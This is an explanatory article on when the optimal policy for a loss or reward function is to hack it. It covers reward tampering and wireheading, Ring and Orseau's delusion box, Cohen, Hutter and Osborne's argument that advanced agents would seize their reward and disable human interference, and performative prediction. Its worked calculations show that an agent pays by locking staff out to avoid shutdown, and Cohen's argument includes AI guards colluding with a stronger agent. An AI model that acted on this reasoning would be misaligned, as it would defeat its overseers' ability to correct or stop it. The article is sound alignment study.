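# When the optimal policy for a loss function is to hack the loss

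## What is an optimal policy, and why do alignment researchers reason about it?

Most current artificial intelligence (AI) comes from machine learning, in which engineers write a rule that scores a program's behaviour instead of specifying the behaviour directly. A training procedure then adjusts the program until it scores well. The rule is called a loss function if lower scores are better and a reward function if higher scores are better, and multiplying by −1 turns either into the other. AI alignment is the field that tries to get AI systems to do what their designers intend. Much of its theory concerns these scoring rules, because a program can score perfectly on a badly chosen rule while doing something nobody wanted.

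An optimal policy for a loss function is the behaviour of a program that does as well on the loss as any program could. Alignment researchers often examine a loss function by working out what such a program would do. If the program runs in the physical world, some computer calculates the loss and stores it in memory as a number. A program with enough access to that computer could write the lowest possible value there and never do the task. Researchers disagree about whether this undermines judging a loss by its optimal policy, and about whether real training ever leads to such a program.

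### Training a digit classifier

For example, a designer might build a program that reads handwritten digits. Its input is a greyscale picture of 96 by 96 pixels, each in one of 256 shades. Its output is one of eleven labels: a digit from 0 to 9, or X if the picture shows no digit or could be read as two different digits. The designer gathers 60,000 such pictures and pays people to label them.

The program is a neural network with perhaps millions of adjustable numbers. During training, it receives one picture at a time and gives each of the eleven labels a probability. The loss function compares these probabilities with the label that a person chose. A common choice is the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability on the right label. If the network puts 0.9 on the right label, the loss is about 0.11; at 0.5 it is 0.69, and at 0.01 it is 4.6. The lowest possible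 loss is 0, when the network gives the right label a probability of 1. The training procedure calculates which way to move each adjustable number to reduce the loss, moves it a little, and repeats this many thousands of times. In deployment, which comes after training, a sorting office might install the network and act on its labels, usually with nobody checking them against the right answers.

*The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial* (2022) also uses image labelling as its example. It treats correct labelling as the true objective and the loss function as an approximation to it. A loss near zero shows that the network does well on the chosen metric, but how accurately it labels the pictures depends on how good a proxy the metric is.

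The word "policy" comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program (the "agent") takes a series of actions and receives a reward after each. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's standard textbook, defines a policy as a mapping from states of the environment to probabilities of taking each possible action. For the digit classifier, the state is the picture and the action is the label, so its policy is the function from pictures to labels.

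### Three choices inside the definition

An optimal policy is one that no other policy beats on expected loss, the average loss over the situations that might come up, each weighted by its probability. In symbols,

$$\pi^* \in \arg\min_{\pi \in \Pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\ell(\pi(x),\,y)\big]$$

Here $\pi$ is a policy, $\Pi$ the set of policies under consideration, $x$ a picture, $y$ its correct label, $D$ the distribution that pictures and labels come from, and $\ell$ the loss on a single picture. The formula uses $\in$ instead of an equals sign because several policies can tie for the minimum. It defines an optimal policy only once we fix $\Pi$ and $D$. It also covers only one picture at a time, so for a program that runs for a while we must also choose how to combine the losses.

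Which policies are optimal depends on the set $\Pi$ of policies being considered. There are $256^{9216}$ possible pictures, a number more than 22,000 digits long. If $\Pi$ contains every function from pictures to labels, one of those functions labels every picture correctly, and that function is optimal. If $\Pi$ contains only networks of some modest size, the best of them may still make mistakes. In both cases, a policy only turns a picture into a label. A program running on a real computer can also write files, open network connections and heat up the processor. Each of these is a side channel, a way of affecting the world other than through the official output. Including programs that use side channels in $\Pi$ can completely change which policies are optimal, even if the loss formula stays the same.

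Which policy is optimal depends on the distribution of inputs as much as on the loss. Machine learning textbooks distinguish the average loss on the available examples (the empirical risk) from the average loss over the whole distribution those examples represent (the true risk). A policy that memorises the 60,000 training pictures and answers X to all others has a perfect empirical risk but is useless in a sorting office. *Prediction can be Outer Aligned at Optimum*, an online essay, points out that this distribution is often hard to define because it depends on where the right answers come from. For a chess program, code can check who won. For a program that predicts what a camera will see, the right answer can be observed later. A digit classifier gets its answers from human labellers, who stop work when training ends, so optimal performance in deployment has to mean agreement with what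 a labeller would have said about the new picture. The hardest case in the essay is a language model such as GPT-3, which learned from a large amount of internet text. Defining the optimal continuation of an unseen prompt requires defining a hypothetical process that would have produced far more text than exists.

Then there is time. Reinforcement learning normally sums rewards over the future. In Sutton and Barto's notation the agent tries to maximise

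$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

where $R_{t+1}$ is the next reward and the discount rate $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, shrinks the weight of later ones. A steady reward of 1 per step adds up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, or 10 when $\gamma$ is 0.9. At $\gamma = 0$ only the next reward counts, and Sutton and Barto call such an agent "myopic".

Suppose the classifier mislabels 5 pictures in 100. It can recalibrate its camera, which guarantees a mistake on the current picture but lowers its error rate to 1 in 100 afterward. Count each mistake as a loss of 1. Over 100 pictures, recalibrating at the start leads to 1 + 99 × 0.01 = 1.99 expected mistakes, compared with 5 without recalibrating, so the policy with the lowest summed loss recalibrates. If each picture is scored separately, with no credit for later ones, recalibrating has an expected loss of 1 and labeling as usual has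 0.05, so the optimal policy never recalibrates. The two ways of counting favor the same policy when each action affects only its own score, as when a classifier's labels have no influence on the next picture, but they can favor different policies when outputs affect later scores.

### The score as a stored number

The textbook diagram of reinforcement learning shows the agent and the environment as separate boxes. The agent sends actions to the environment, which returns states and rewards. Sutton and Barto recognize that an animal or a robot presumably computes its reward somewhere inside its body. They still place that computation outside the agent, because it defines the task and so "must be beyond its ability to change arbitrarily". The line between agent and environment therefore marks the limit of the agent's control, whatever the agent may know about the other side. This convention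 is sensible for proving theorems, but it assumes that the agent can't change how its reward is computed, which may not be true of the hardware it runs on.

On a real machine, the digit classifier's loss comes from a series of steps that one could trace with a debugger. A scanner turns paper into pixels, and a file on disk holds the human labels. A few lines of code read the network's output and the label, take a logarithm, and write the loss to a location in memory, where other code reads it. A process that can edit the label file, the code or the memory location can change the loss without classifying digits any more accurately.

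The intended loss is the score the designer means to compute, which here is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the label a careful person would choose. The recorded loss is the number the machine stores. Normally the two are equal, so there is no need to distinguish them.

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, draw the same distinction for rewards. They contrast the intended reward, which encourages completion of the task, with the observed reward, which is whatever the agent receives. They say the machinery that produces the observed reward typically includes a reward function, usually a program on a nearby computer, and some means of collecting sensory data for it. There may also be a way for the user to update the function. They define tampering as inappropriate influence on any of this machinery,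 and distinguish it from gaming, in which the agent collects unintended reward without interfering with the machinery. "Hacking the loss" can refer to either. For example, if every 7 in a dataset came from a scanner with one dead pixel, a classifier that identifies 7s only by that pixel is gaming, while one that rewrites the label file is tampering.

The small classifier in the example, whose only output is a label, almost certainly could not get at a file or a memory location. But a narrow official output gives less protection than it appears to. Everitt and colleagues cite a bug in some versions of the video game Super Mario that makes the console run arbitrary code after a particular sequence of moves, so a capable player using only the game's controls could in principle set the score directly. Their condition for tampering is that the actions that optimise the reward take place in the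 same environment that computes it, and the real world meets this condition.

### Outer and inner alignment

A trained system can behave badly because its loss function is wrong or because training went wrong. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) sorts accidents roughly this way. A designer may write down the wrong objective, so that maximising it does harm "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data". Or the objective may be correct, but the system still goes wrong because it learned from too little data or the wrong data. Researchers reason about optimal policies mainly because assuming a perfect optimiser removes the second kind of failure and isolates the first. The paper gives the example of an office-cleaning robot that is rewarded for an environment free of messes and might disable its vision so that it finds none, a problem that more practice at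 cleaning would not fix.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, introduced the terms "outer alignment" and "inner alignment". Outer alignment means matching the loss function to what the programmers want. The paper calls a trained model a "mesa-optimizer" if it searches for ways to achieve some objective, and inner alignment means matching that objective to the loss function. If the labellers wrote "1" on every 7 with a bar through it, a classifier that minimises the loss will misread barred sevens, which is an outer alignment failure. A digit classifier hardly pursues any objective, so it offers no natural example of an inner alignment failure. A program trained on mazes with the exit always in the top right corner might learn to seek top right corners, even though the loss measured whether it reached the exit.

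Economic theory makes much the same division. *Misaligned by Design* (2025) defines external alignment for classifiers, such as one that diagnoses pneumonia. A loss is externally aligned if it leads to a model that, combined with a rule for turning probabilities into decisions, maximises the human user's expected utility. Including the decision rule is useful because a loss can be right only when combined with that rule. For example, a sorting office where misreading a 7 is much worse than rejecting an envelope may want the answer X whenever the network is only 60% sure.

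### Hubinger's test

Asking whether a loss function "matches" an intention is still vague. In January 2020, Hubinger, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI, proposed a more precise condition. A loss function is outer aligned at optimum if every model that performs optimally on it is aligned with our goals, meaning that the model is at least trying to do what we want.

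In symbols, let $\mathcal{M}$ be the set of all models, each a function from inputs to outputs, and let $L$ be a loss that gives every model $M$ a single number (any averaging over pictures has already happened inside $L$). Write the minimum as

$$\ell^* = \min_{M \in \mathcal{M}} L(M)$$

Then $L$ is outer aligned at optimum if, for every $M$ with $L(M) = \ell^*$, $M$ is trying to do what we want.

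The word "every" in this condition means that a loss fails if even one of its minimisers is bad, however many good ones tie with it. "Trying" allows for honest mistakes, but it is the only part of the condition without a formula. The condition doesn't involve training, so a designer can in principle apply it before building anything. Hubinger thought it worth applying because a loss that passes should hold up better as training methods grow stronger.

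Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, asked informally whether we would like a model that was trying to optimise the given loss. He used this question to compare proposed training schemes, and for at least one of them his verdict depended on how models that are optimal in training behave in deployment. A later clarification, *Clarifying inner alignment terminology*, takes the idealisation of perfect training with infinite data to mean that the model has optimal loss on all the data it ever encounters, including in deployment. The classifier that memorised its 60,000 pictures is therefore not optimal in this sense. For reinforcement learning, the clarification instead uses the optimal policy "on the actual MDP that it experiences". An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the formal model of states, actions and rewards in Sutton and Barto's chapter.

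When a program runs in the world, the process it actually interacts with includes the computer that records its loss. If $L$ is that recorded loss and $\mathcal{M}$ includes programs that can access the computer, a program can minimise $L$ without reading digits. It can set the recorded loss to the lowest value the memory location can hold and leave it there. This either ties with or beats honest classification, depending on details such as how often an honest classifier makes mistakes, but a tie is enough to fail Hubinger's test.

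Such a program is easy to confuse with a classifier whose *output* is constant. If all eleven labels are equally common and a classifier gives each a probability of 1/11 for every picture, its loss is the natural logarithm of 11, about 2.40.

| Policy | Intended loss | Recorded loss |
|---|---|---|
| Puts full confidence in the right label every time | 0 | 0 |
| Gives the same output for every picture | 2.40 | 2.40 |
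| Gives the same output for every picture and overwrites the stored loss with 0 | 2.40 | 0 |

The lazy classifier is far from optimal under cross-entropy, but it is optimal under a different loss. Suppose the designer drops the labels and scores the network on giving the same output for two photographs of the same digit. A network that gives the same output for every photograph then gets a perfect score without doing the task. This is also a degenerate optimum, but the recorded loss is still exactly what the formula yields, so the designer can fix the problem by choosing a better formula, such as one that also penalises equal outputs for different digits. A better formula would not fix the program in the last row of the table, because the number in memory no longer comes from the formula.

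## Why would an optimal policy tamper with its own loss?

Suppose the sorting office replaces its digit classifier with an agent that can also run programs on the office computer. The agent sees one picture per step, and the office software stores a reward of 1 for a right label and 0 for a wrong one. (Most of the literature on this problem uses rewards instead of losses, and rewards are easier to add up over time.) The handwriting is so bad that even the best possible reader gets only 90% of the labels right, so honest work earns at most 0.9 per step on average. The agent could instead spend five steps breaking into the memory location that holds the reward. It would label nothing and earn 0 during those steps, but afterwards it could store a 1 at every step forever.

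With a discount rate of 0.99, reading digits honestly totals 0.9/(1 − 0.99) = 90 and tampering totals 0.99⁵/(1 − 0.99), or about 95.1, so the optimal policy tampers. With a discount rate of 0.9, the totals are 9 and about 5.9, so the optimal policy reads digits honestly.

More generally, let $h$ be the reward per step for honest work, $M$ the largest value the memory location can hold, and $k$ the number of steps it takes to break in. Tampering is better when

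$$\frac{\gamma^k M}{1-\gamma} > \frac{h}{1-\gamma}, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad \gamma^k > \frac{h}{M}$$

In the sorting office, this happens once $\gamma$ exceeds about 0.979. If we drop discounting and run the agent for a fixed number of steps $N$, honest work earns $0.9N$ and tampering earns $N-5$, so tampering earns more in any run longer than 50 steps. The table shows results for other numbers.

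| Honest reward per step | Largest storable reward | Discount rate | Honest total | Tampering total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.99 | 90 | 95.1 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 9 | 5.9 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.99 | 100 | 95.1 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.99 | 100 | 190.2 |

A digit reader that never makes a mistake already earns the maximum, so it would gain nothing by breaking in and would lose five steps of reward. Everitt and colleagues make a similar exception for a reward function that already gives every state the maximum reward. But the exception disappears if the memory location accepts numbers larger than honest work can earn. *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of idealised reinforcement learning agents, includes a grid world where an agent that visits a special tile can change its own sensors so that every later reward reads as the largest number the software can safely handle, about 10¹⁶. If the office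 computer allowed that number, a perfect digit reader would prefer honest work only if $\gamma$ were below about 0.0006.

So tampering is optimal in this example if the agent has a route to the stored reward, counts rewards far enough ahead to make up for what it loses by breaking in, and can't already reach the limit without tampering. This behaviour is usually called wireheading. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) treats it as the kind of reward hacking in which an agent interferes with how its reward is computed or observed.

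The calculation leaves out the office staff, who might notice that the mail has stopped moving. Suppose that once the agent starts storing 1s, there is a 1% chance per step that someone switches it off, after which it gets no more reward. With a discount rate of 0.99, the total for tampering falls to about 48, well below the 90 for honest work. But the agent could lock the staff out before it touches the stored reward. Even if this takes five extra steps, tampering still comes out slightly ahead of honest work. With a discount rate of 0.999, it can take about 100 extra steps. An agent that plans further ahead therefore has more reason to tamper and can also devote more time to protecting the result.

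These totals only show which policy is best, and a trained agent may never find it. In *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026), agents earned bounded rewards for relieving internal needs. They relieved those needs but left their task unsolved, even though solving it was optimal at every setting checked.

### Why the agent has a route to its reward

On a real machine, whether the agent can tamper with its reward depends on physics and on how well the engineers secured the computer. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) uses two characters to contrast an agent outside its environment with one inside it. Alexei is playing a video game, which he sees only through the screen and affects only through the controller, so he can treat the game as a function from button presses to pixels. Emmy lives inside the environment she is trying to change and is made of the same material as everything else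 in it.

Alexei can only change his score by pressing buttons. A bug in the game, like the one in Super Mario, is part of the function he is playing against. Emmy has no fixed set of inputs and outputs. The office agent is like Emmy. Its reward sits in a memory chip in the same building as its processor, and it might affect the scanner, the network cable and the staff. Amodei and colleagues conclude that nobody can build a perfectly faithful implementation of an abstract objective, because some sequences of actions physically replace the objective with something else. They also worry that an agent wouldn't be inclined to stop once it had found an easy way to get high reward.

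Marcus Hutter's AIXI is the standard formal model of an agent like Alexei. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could simulate, gives more weight to those with shorter programs, and picks the action with the highest expected total reward. No real computer could run it. Demski and Garrabrant call such agents "dualistic" because they exist outside their environment and exchange only actions, observations and rewards with it.

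Being inside the environment also makes it harder to say what an optimal choice is. Picking the best action requires a function from actions to rewards. An agent that is part of the world might be able to predict its own behaviour. If it is certain that it won't take some action, that action has probability zero, and the expected reward given that action is 0/0, which is undefined. The sorting-office calculation avoids this difficulty because someone outside the office lists the policies and compares their totals. That is enough to judge a loss function, but it doesn't explain how an agent inside the office would reason its way to tampering.

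### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau gave an AIXI-like agent a way to tamper with its observations. They put a "delusion box" between the agent and the world. At each step, the agent sends an action to the world and a small program to the box. The box runs the program on the world's observation and passes the result to the agent. At first the program leaves the observation unchanged. The box represents any way a real agent might control its own inputs, such as reprogramming the hardware that delivers its reward.

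They then asked which of four kinds of agents, each with a different goal, would use the box. They assumed that each agent had explored enough to be fairly confident that the box exists, and they argued informally instead of giving full proofs.

A reinforcement learning agent uses the box, because its reward arrives as part of its observation and the box can replace it with 1, the maximum. Let $P$ be the agent's probability that there is a box, and $\bar r$ the average reward it expects if there is one and it doesn't use it. Using the box is worth more than $P$. Not using it is worth less than $P\bar r + (1-P)$, even if we generously assume that the agent gets full reward in a world without a box. The agent will therefore use the box by the time

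$$P > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

If honest work earns 0.5, the agent uses the box by the time it is 67% sure that the box exists. If honest work earns 0.9, the figure rises to 91%. If it earns 1, no probability is high enough, just as the perfect digit reader has no reason to tamper.

The goal-seeking agent gets a utility of 1 the first time its observations show that it has achieved some goal, and this utility halves with every step of delay. It uses the box if faking the observations is quicker than achieving the goal. If faking takes one step and achieving the goal takes five, the agent will try the box when the probability that it exists is above 1/16. The prediction-seeking agent gets a utility of 1 each time it correctly predicts its next observation, so it programs the box to produce observations that are easy to predict.

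Only the knowledge-seeking agent avoids relying on the box. It tries to rule out as many hypotheses about its environment as it can, and it learns nothing more about the outside world from a box that shows it the output of its own program. Ring and Orseau suggest that this kind of agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. Its designers intended it to learn about the world, and it does, but a sorting office would still need some way to make it sort mail.

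The reinforcement learning agent can fake its reward without changing the rest of its observation, so it can still observe the world. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace the observations themselves, so they no longer can. This difference matters in the second half of the paper, where the world can overwrite the agent's code. In a simplified version of this setting, the optimal reinforcement learning agent behaves exactly like an agent whose only goal is to survive, because the box already guarantees it full reward and only a change to its code could lower its total.

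Bill Hibbard proposed calculating an agent's utility from its model of the world instead of from its raw observations. He accepts in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* that this requires an accurate model, but notes that an agent with an inaccurate model has simpler problems, such as mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer and shooting itself.

### Three things to tamper with

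The delusion box alters what the agent observes. Everitt and colleagues distinguish this from two other ways to tamper.

An agent can tamper with its reward function. In the sorting office, it could edit the code to count every label as right. If people keep correcting the reward function as the agent works, the agent can also tamper with their feedback, for example by hiding misrouted letters from the supervisor or persuading her that they were addressed badly. Amodei and colleagues point out that relying on human feedback can give an agent a reason to coerce or harm the person who provides it.

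Finally, an agent can tamper with the inputs to the reward function. Everitt and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that stops driving because it has found a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to be at its destination. Their real example is people who use virtual reality partly to trick their own sense of reward into responding to more interesting surroundings. They also describe input tampering as a kind of gaming, since the reward function is intact but receives false information.

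Causal influence diagrams can help us work out when an agent has a reason to tamper. Squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for the rewards it tries to maximise, and circles for everything else. An arrow into a circle or a diamond shows a causal influence. An arrow into a square shows what information the agent has when it decides. If arrows lead from a decision, through a circle, to a reward, the agent can affect whatever the circle represents and might gain by doing so.

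Paths that go through one of the agent's later decisions are an exception. If the office agent wipes dust off the scanner, it earns more only because it sees better when it next chooses a label. Everitt and colleagues count this as a reason to get better information. They use "tampering incentive" only when a path reaches the reward without passing through another of the agent's decisions.

Their running example is a small grid world in which the agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds there and no rocks. The recorded reward at time $t$ is

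$$R_t = \Theta^{\text{diamond}}_t \times (\text{diamonds in goal area}) + \Theta^{\text{rock}}_t \times (\text{rocks in goal area})$$

Each parameter $\Theta$ is either +1 or −1. The parameters start with the wrong values, so the agent gets reward for rocks instead of diamonds. A user stands on one of the squares, and if the agent goes there, the parameters change to the values the designers intended, +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks. Each parameter also has its own square, and when the agent steps on that square, the parameter's sign flips.

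Let $A_1$ be the agent's first action, $S_2$ the positions of the objects afterwards, $\Theta_2$ the parameters afterwards and $R_2$ the reward that follows. The diagram has two paths from the action to this reward:

$$A_1 \to S_2 \to R_2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad A_1 \to \Theta_2 \to R_2$$

The path through $S_2$ is the intended one, where the agent earns reward by moving objects. The path through $\Theta_2$ gives the agent an incentive to tamper with the parameters. An optimal agent uses both paths. It sets both parameters to +1, then collects rocks as well as diamonds. One rock and one diamond in the goal area then give a recorded reward of 2. Under the intended parameters, the pair is worth 0 and the diamond alone would be worth 1. If the agent couldn't affect the parameters, the arrow from $A_1$ to $\Theta_2$ would disappear and only the path through $S_2$ would remain. Everitt and colleagues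 use the diagrams to look for changes to an agent's objective that also remove the path through $\Theta_2$.

A diagram like this can show that an agent might gain from tampering, but it contains no numbers, so it can't show whether tampering gets more reward than honest work. It also uses the same arrow for tampering and for legitimate correction, because visiting the user changes the parameters too. To distinguish the two, the designers have to specify separately that the agent should neither walk around the user nor step on the parameter squares. Everitt and colleagues conclude that a standard Markov decision process doesn't contain enough information to determine what counts as tampering with the reward function.

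In another version of the grid world, the agent can in effect tape pictures of diamonds to its own camera lens. The camera shows four squares, and the reward depends on how many diamonds appear to be in the goal area. The most rewarding policy is to cover all four squares with fake diamonds and then walk to the goal area. Here the agent uses the same camera as the reward function, so taping over the lens also hides the real world from the agent. If the reward function had its own camera, the agent could fool it without giving up any information, and the incentive to tamper would be stronger.

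### Would an advanced agent discover this by itself?

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that a sufficiently advanced agent would work out for itself that it could gain by tampering. Cohen explains the argument step by step in an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea, *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*.

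Imagine a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1 showing how good the world is. We want an agent to increase this number, so we point a camera at the box, use software to read the digits, and send the result to the agent as its reward. The agent has to learn what determines its reward, and at least two hypotheses fit everything it has seen:

- its reward is the number on the box (Cohen calls this the distal model);
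- its reward is the number that the camera sees (the proximal model).

An agent that believed the distal model would try to make the world better. But the agent can test the two models by putting a piece of paper with a different number on it in front of the camera. The reward will match the paper, which refutes the distal model. No corresponding experiment would refute only the proximal model, because the reward does come through the camera. The agent should then try to control what the camera sees and make sure nobody ever interferes.

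The argument depends on six assumptions. The table gives each with a case where it would fail.

| Assumption about a sufficiently advanced agent | Where it would fail |
|---|---|
| 1. It forms hypotheses about an unknown environment at least as well as humans do | A narrow task that a fixed routine can handle |
| 2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, and gathers information when that is worthwhile | An agent deliberately designed to plan differently |
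| 3. It doesn't start with a strong bias toward the distal model | A chess program, for which "reward comes from winning" is much simpler than any theory about computers |
| 4. Experiments are cheap compared with what it could gain | An agent that counts only the next few rewards |
| 5. It has enough possible actions that some plan would give it lasting control of its reward | An agent that can only make chess moves |
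| 6. It can beat weaker opponents in any contest that it's possible to win | An agent no more capable than the people trying to stop it |

The last two assumptions extend the argument from an agent that covers a camera with a piece of paper to one that causes a catastrophe. An agent that had covered the camera would already be getting full reward, so it could only improve its prospects by making interruptions less likely. In the interview, Cohen says that such an agent would act to raise its chance of keeping full reward for a million years from 1 − 10⁻⁶ to 1 − 10⁻⁷, even if that meant building a defence against comets. Humans would want some of the same energy to grow food. In an article that The Decoder reprinted, Cohen and Hutter write that humanity would probably not survive if someone deployed a sufficiently advanced reinforcement learning agent.

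One of the interviewers asks why the agent wouldn't just hack its own memory, which sounds much easier than taking over the world. Cohen answers that people would notice and shut it down, so hacking alone would be a poor way to get reward over the long run. The agent would also need to stop people from interfering. The sorting-office numbers give the same result when there is a 1% risk of shutdown, but tampering isn't worth it if securing the memory location takes too long. The danger therefore depends a lot on how far ahead the agent plans, and Cohen agrees that a sufficiently short-sighted agent shouldn't behave this way.

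Another suggestion is to show the agent examples of tampering during training and press a button to tell it that those rewards don't count. Cohen replies that the agent could adopt a new proximal model, in which reward is what the camera sees whenever nobody is pressing the button. But he thinks tricks like this might make the proximal model so complicated that the agent never considers it, which would break assumption 3, and he would like to see people try them.

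Cohen expects AI systems used as guards to have the same incentive to tamper if they are also advanced agents that try to maximise reward. A more capable agent could offer to secure maximum reward for all of them, and the guards would have no reason to refuse. This argument only applies to guards that satisfy the first four assumptions, so it doesn't cover a short-sighted guard, for example.

The most fundamental objection is that a trained agent may not be trying to get reward at all. Alex Turner has argued that reinforcement learning agents don't optimise for reward. The interviewer compares training to breeding dogs. If you always breed from the dog that does best at a trick, you may end up with dogs that are excellent at the trick but know nothing about the selection process.

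Cohen replies that some tasks can't be done well without deliberately pursuing reward. Suppose we keep giving an agent new video games and let it play each one 50 times. To do well, it has to use its scores from the first few attempts to work out what counts as success, then pursue that in the remaining attempts. He thinks an agent capable of this would consider the same strategy in other settings.

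The follow-up essay *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument* also responds to the point that humans learn partly from rewards in the brain but mostly don't try to maximise them. It argues that humans also have innate drives, so they tell us little about an agent that learns only from reward.

The video game example is convincing for agents that must learn what their task is while doing it. It is less convincing for a system whose task stays the same, and Cohen accepts that a chess program could get superhuman reward just by trying to win at chess. Even in the video game case, an agent that learns from its score might care about winning the game or about the number on the screen. Determining which still requires the assumption that the agent takes the proximal model seriously.

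Cohen's essay also estimates how likely the assumptions are to fail if at least ten groups run very advanced agents without trying to avoid them. He gives a 40% chance that assumption 2 fails for at least 40% of these agents, but only a 5% chance that it fails for at least 90%. He gives a 25% chance that assumption 3 fails for at least 35% of them, and a 3% chance that it fails for at least 90%. He gives a 10% chance that every one of these agents violates at least one of the six assumptions. These figures are his own judgments, and he says he deliberately made them optimistic.

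## Can perfect prediction also be strange?

A weather forecaster seems to have much less opportunity to hack its loss than the sorting-office agent. It forecasts a chance of rain, and the loss function later compares the forecast with the weather, which the forecast doesn't affect. Some researchers have therefore proposed building powerful AI systems as "oracles", which make forecasts but don't pursue goals of their own. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) describes this as a design that could be safer and still useful.

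The usual losses for forecasting also seem to encourage honesty. If the real chance of rain is 70% and the forecaster announces a probability $p$, its expected log loss is

$$-0.7\ln p - 0.3\ln(1-p)$$

The expected loss is 0.611 nats (the unit of log loss when the logarithm is natural) at $p = 0.7$, 0.693 at $p = 0.5$ and 0.765 at $p = 0.9$. Any forecast other than 70% gives a higher expected loss. Statisticians call a scoring rule "strictly proper" if the honest forecast is the single best one whatever the true probability is.

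This result assumes that the forecast has no effect on the weather. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that most work on scoring rules assumes this, and that McCarthy stated it explicitly in 1956. If we add up the loss over many forecasts, we also have to assume that today's forecast doesn't affect what we ask tomorrow. The optimal policy can change a lot when either assumption fails.

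### Choosing the questions

Rohin Shah, an AI alignment researcher, gave an example of strange but perfect prediction in the discussion under Lukas Finnveden's essay *Prediction can be Outer Aligned at Optimum*. Suppose we count everything a predictor can affect, including through side channels. Shah argues that the optimal policy is then for the predictor to take over the world and feed itself inputs whose correct outputs it already knows, which makes its loss zero from then on.

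Suppose the digit classifier has an average loss of 0.1 on messy handwriting, or 100,000 in total over a million envelopes. If it could arrange to receive only neatly printed 3s, its loss would fall to almost zero. It wouldn't have to edit a label or touch the memory location. Each answer would be correct, and the recorded loss would equal the intended loss on every picture.

What changes is the distribution of pictures. The formula for an optimal policy treated this distribution, $D$, as given. If the policy can influence what it is asked, the quantity to minimise becomes

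$$L(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D(\pi)}\big[\ell(\pi(x),\,y)\big]$$

where $D(\pi)$ is the distribution that results from running $\pi$. A policy can now reduce its loss by giving better answers or by getting easier questions. This is gaming, so better security around the stored loss wouldn't prevent it.

Like the perfect digit reader, a predictor that already knew every answer would gain nothing from easier questions. Shah makes a similar point about an image classifier that can act only through its labels. In principle, it could exploit the butterfly effect by choosing labels whose tiny consequences eventually give it control of the world, but that might not beat a policy that magically knows every right label. But most questions about the real world leave some uncertainty, and in those cases easier questions strictly reduce the loss.

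A language model might not need a side channel either. Finnveden imagines that researchers are reading GPT-3's output on a test set, and that some string of text would drive them mad and make them hand over control of the world. To write the string, the model would have to predict some words wrongly. Suppose this adds 1,000 nats of loss, and honest prediction has a loss of 2 nats per word. The model would then save 2 nats on each word of text it already knows, so it would make up the added loss after 500 words. Finnveden agrees that minimising total loss over the history of the world would plausibly involve a takeover, which is one reason he prefers to define optimal performance one prediction at a time.

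Shah has the same worry about a loss function that amounts to "do the best possible science". The policy that literally optimizes this loss would seize computers, robots and laboratories, because these help with science. Finnveden accepts this for systems that interact with the world and learn from reward, but not for something like AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

### Forecasts that make themselves true

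A forecaster can also change the answer to a question it didn't choose. Imagine that it publishes the probability that a certain bank will survive the week, and the bank's customers read it. If it announces 50%, enough of them withdraw their money that the bank really does have a 50% chance. If it announces 99%, they stay calm and the chance really is 99%. Both forecasts are honest, but their expected losses are very different:

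$$-0.5\ln 0.5 - 0.5\ln 0.5 \approx 0.693$$

$$-0.99\ln 0.99 - 0.01\ln 0.01 \approx 0.056$$

The second forecast gets the lower loss because it makes the world more predictable. It also happens to be good for the customers, but the loss doesn't measure their welfare. If announcing a 1% chance of survival also made that forecast accurate, its expected loss would be 0.056 too, and a policy that ruined the bank would be just as optimal as one that saved it. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) gives the extreme version of this worry, that a dead human is much more predictable than a live one.

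Finnveden raises the same possibility and refers readers to Abram Demski's "Parable of Predict-O-Matic", which is about an imaginary prediction machine. *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)* (John_Maxwell, 2019) responds to the parable with a "dualist" version of the machine, whose model of the world may happen to include a thing called the Predict-O-Matic. Whether a predictor recognises itself in its own model could affect how it chooses its forecasts, but it does not change which policy is optimal, because customers who read "99%" react the same way whatever the forecaster believes about itself.

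Machine learning researchers call this "performative prediction". *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that thinks a borrower is likely to default. The bank charges a high interest rate to cover the risk, and the high rate makes default more likely.

### Is the best forecast at least honest?

In the bank example, both announcements were accurate once the customers had reacted. Oesterheld and colleagues asked whether the forecast with the best expected score is always accurate in this way. They write $f(p)$ for the actual probability of an event after the forecaster announces $p$, and call a forecast a fixed point if $f(p) = p$. If $f$ is continuous, at least one fixed point exists.

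Their example is a newspaper's AI that predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. The probability of a run is

$$f(p) = p - \tfrac{3}{2}\left(p-\tfrac{1}{10}\right)\left(p-\tfrac{3}{5}\right)\left(p-\tfrac{9}{10}\right)$$

so the honest forecasts are 10%, 60% and 90%. The table applies the log loss to these three forecasts and two dishonest ones.

| Announced chance of a run | Actual chance | Expected log loss |
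|---|---|---|
| 6% | 8.7% | 0.302 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.325 |
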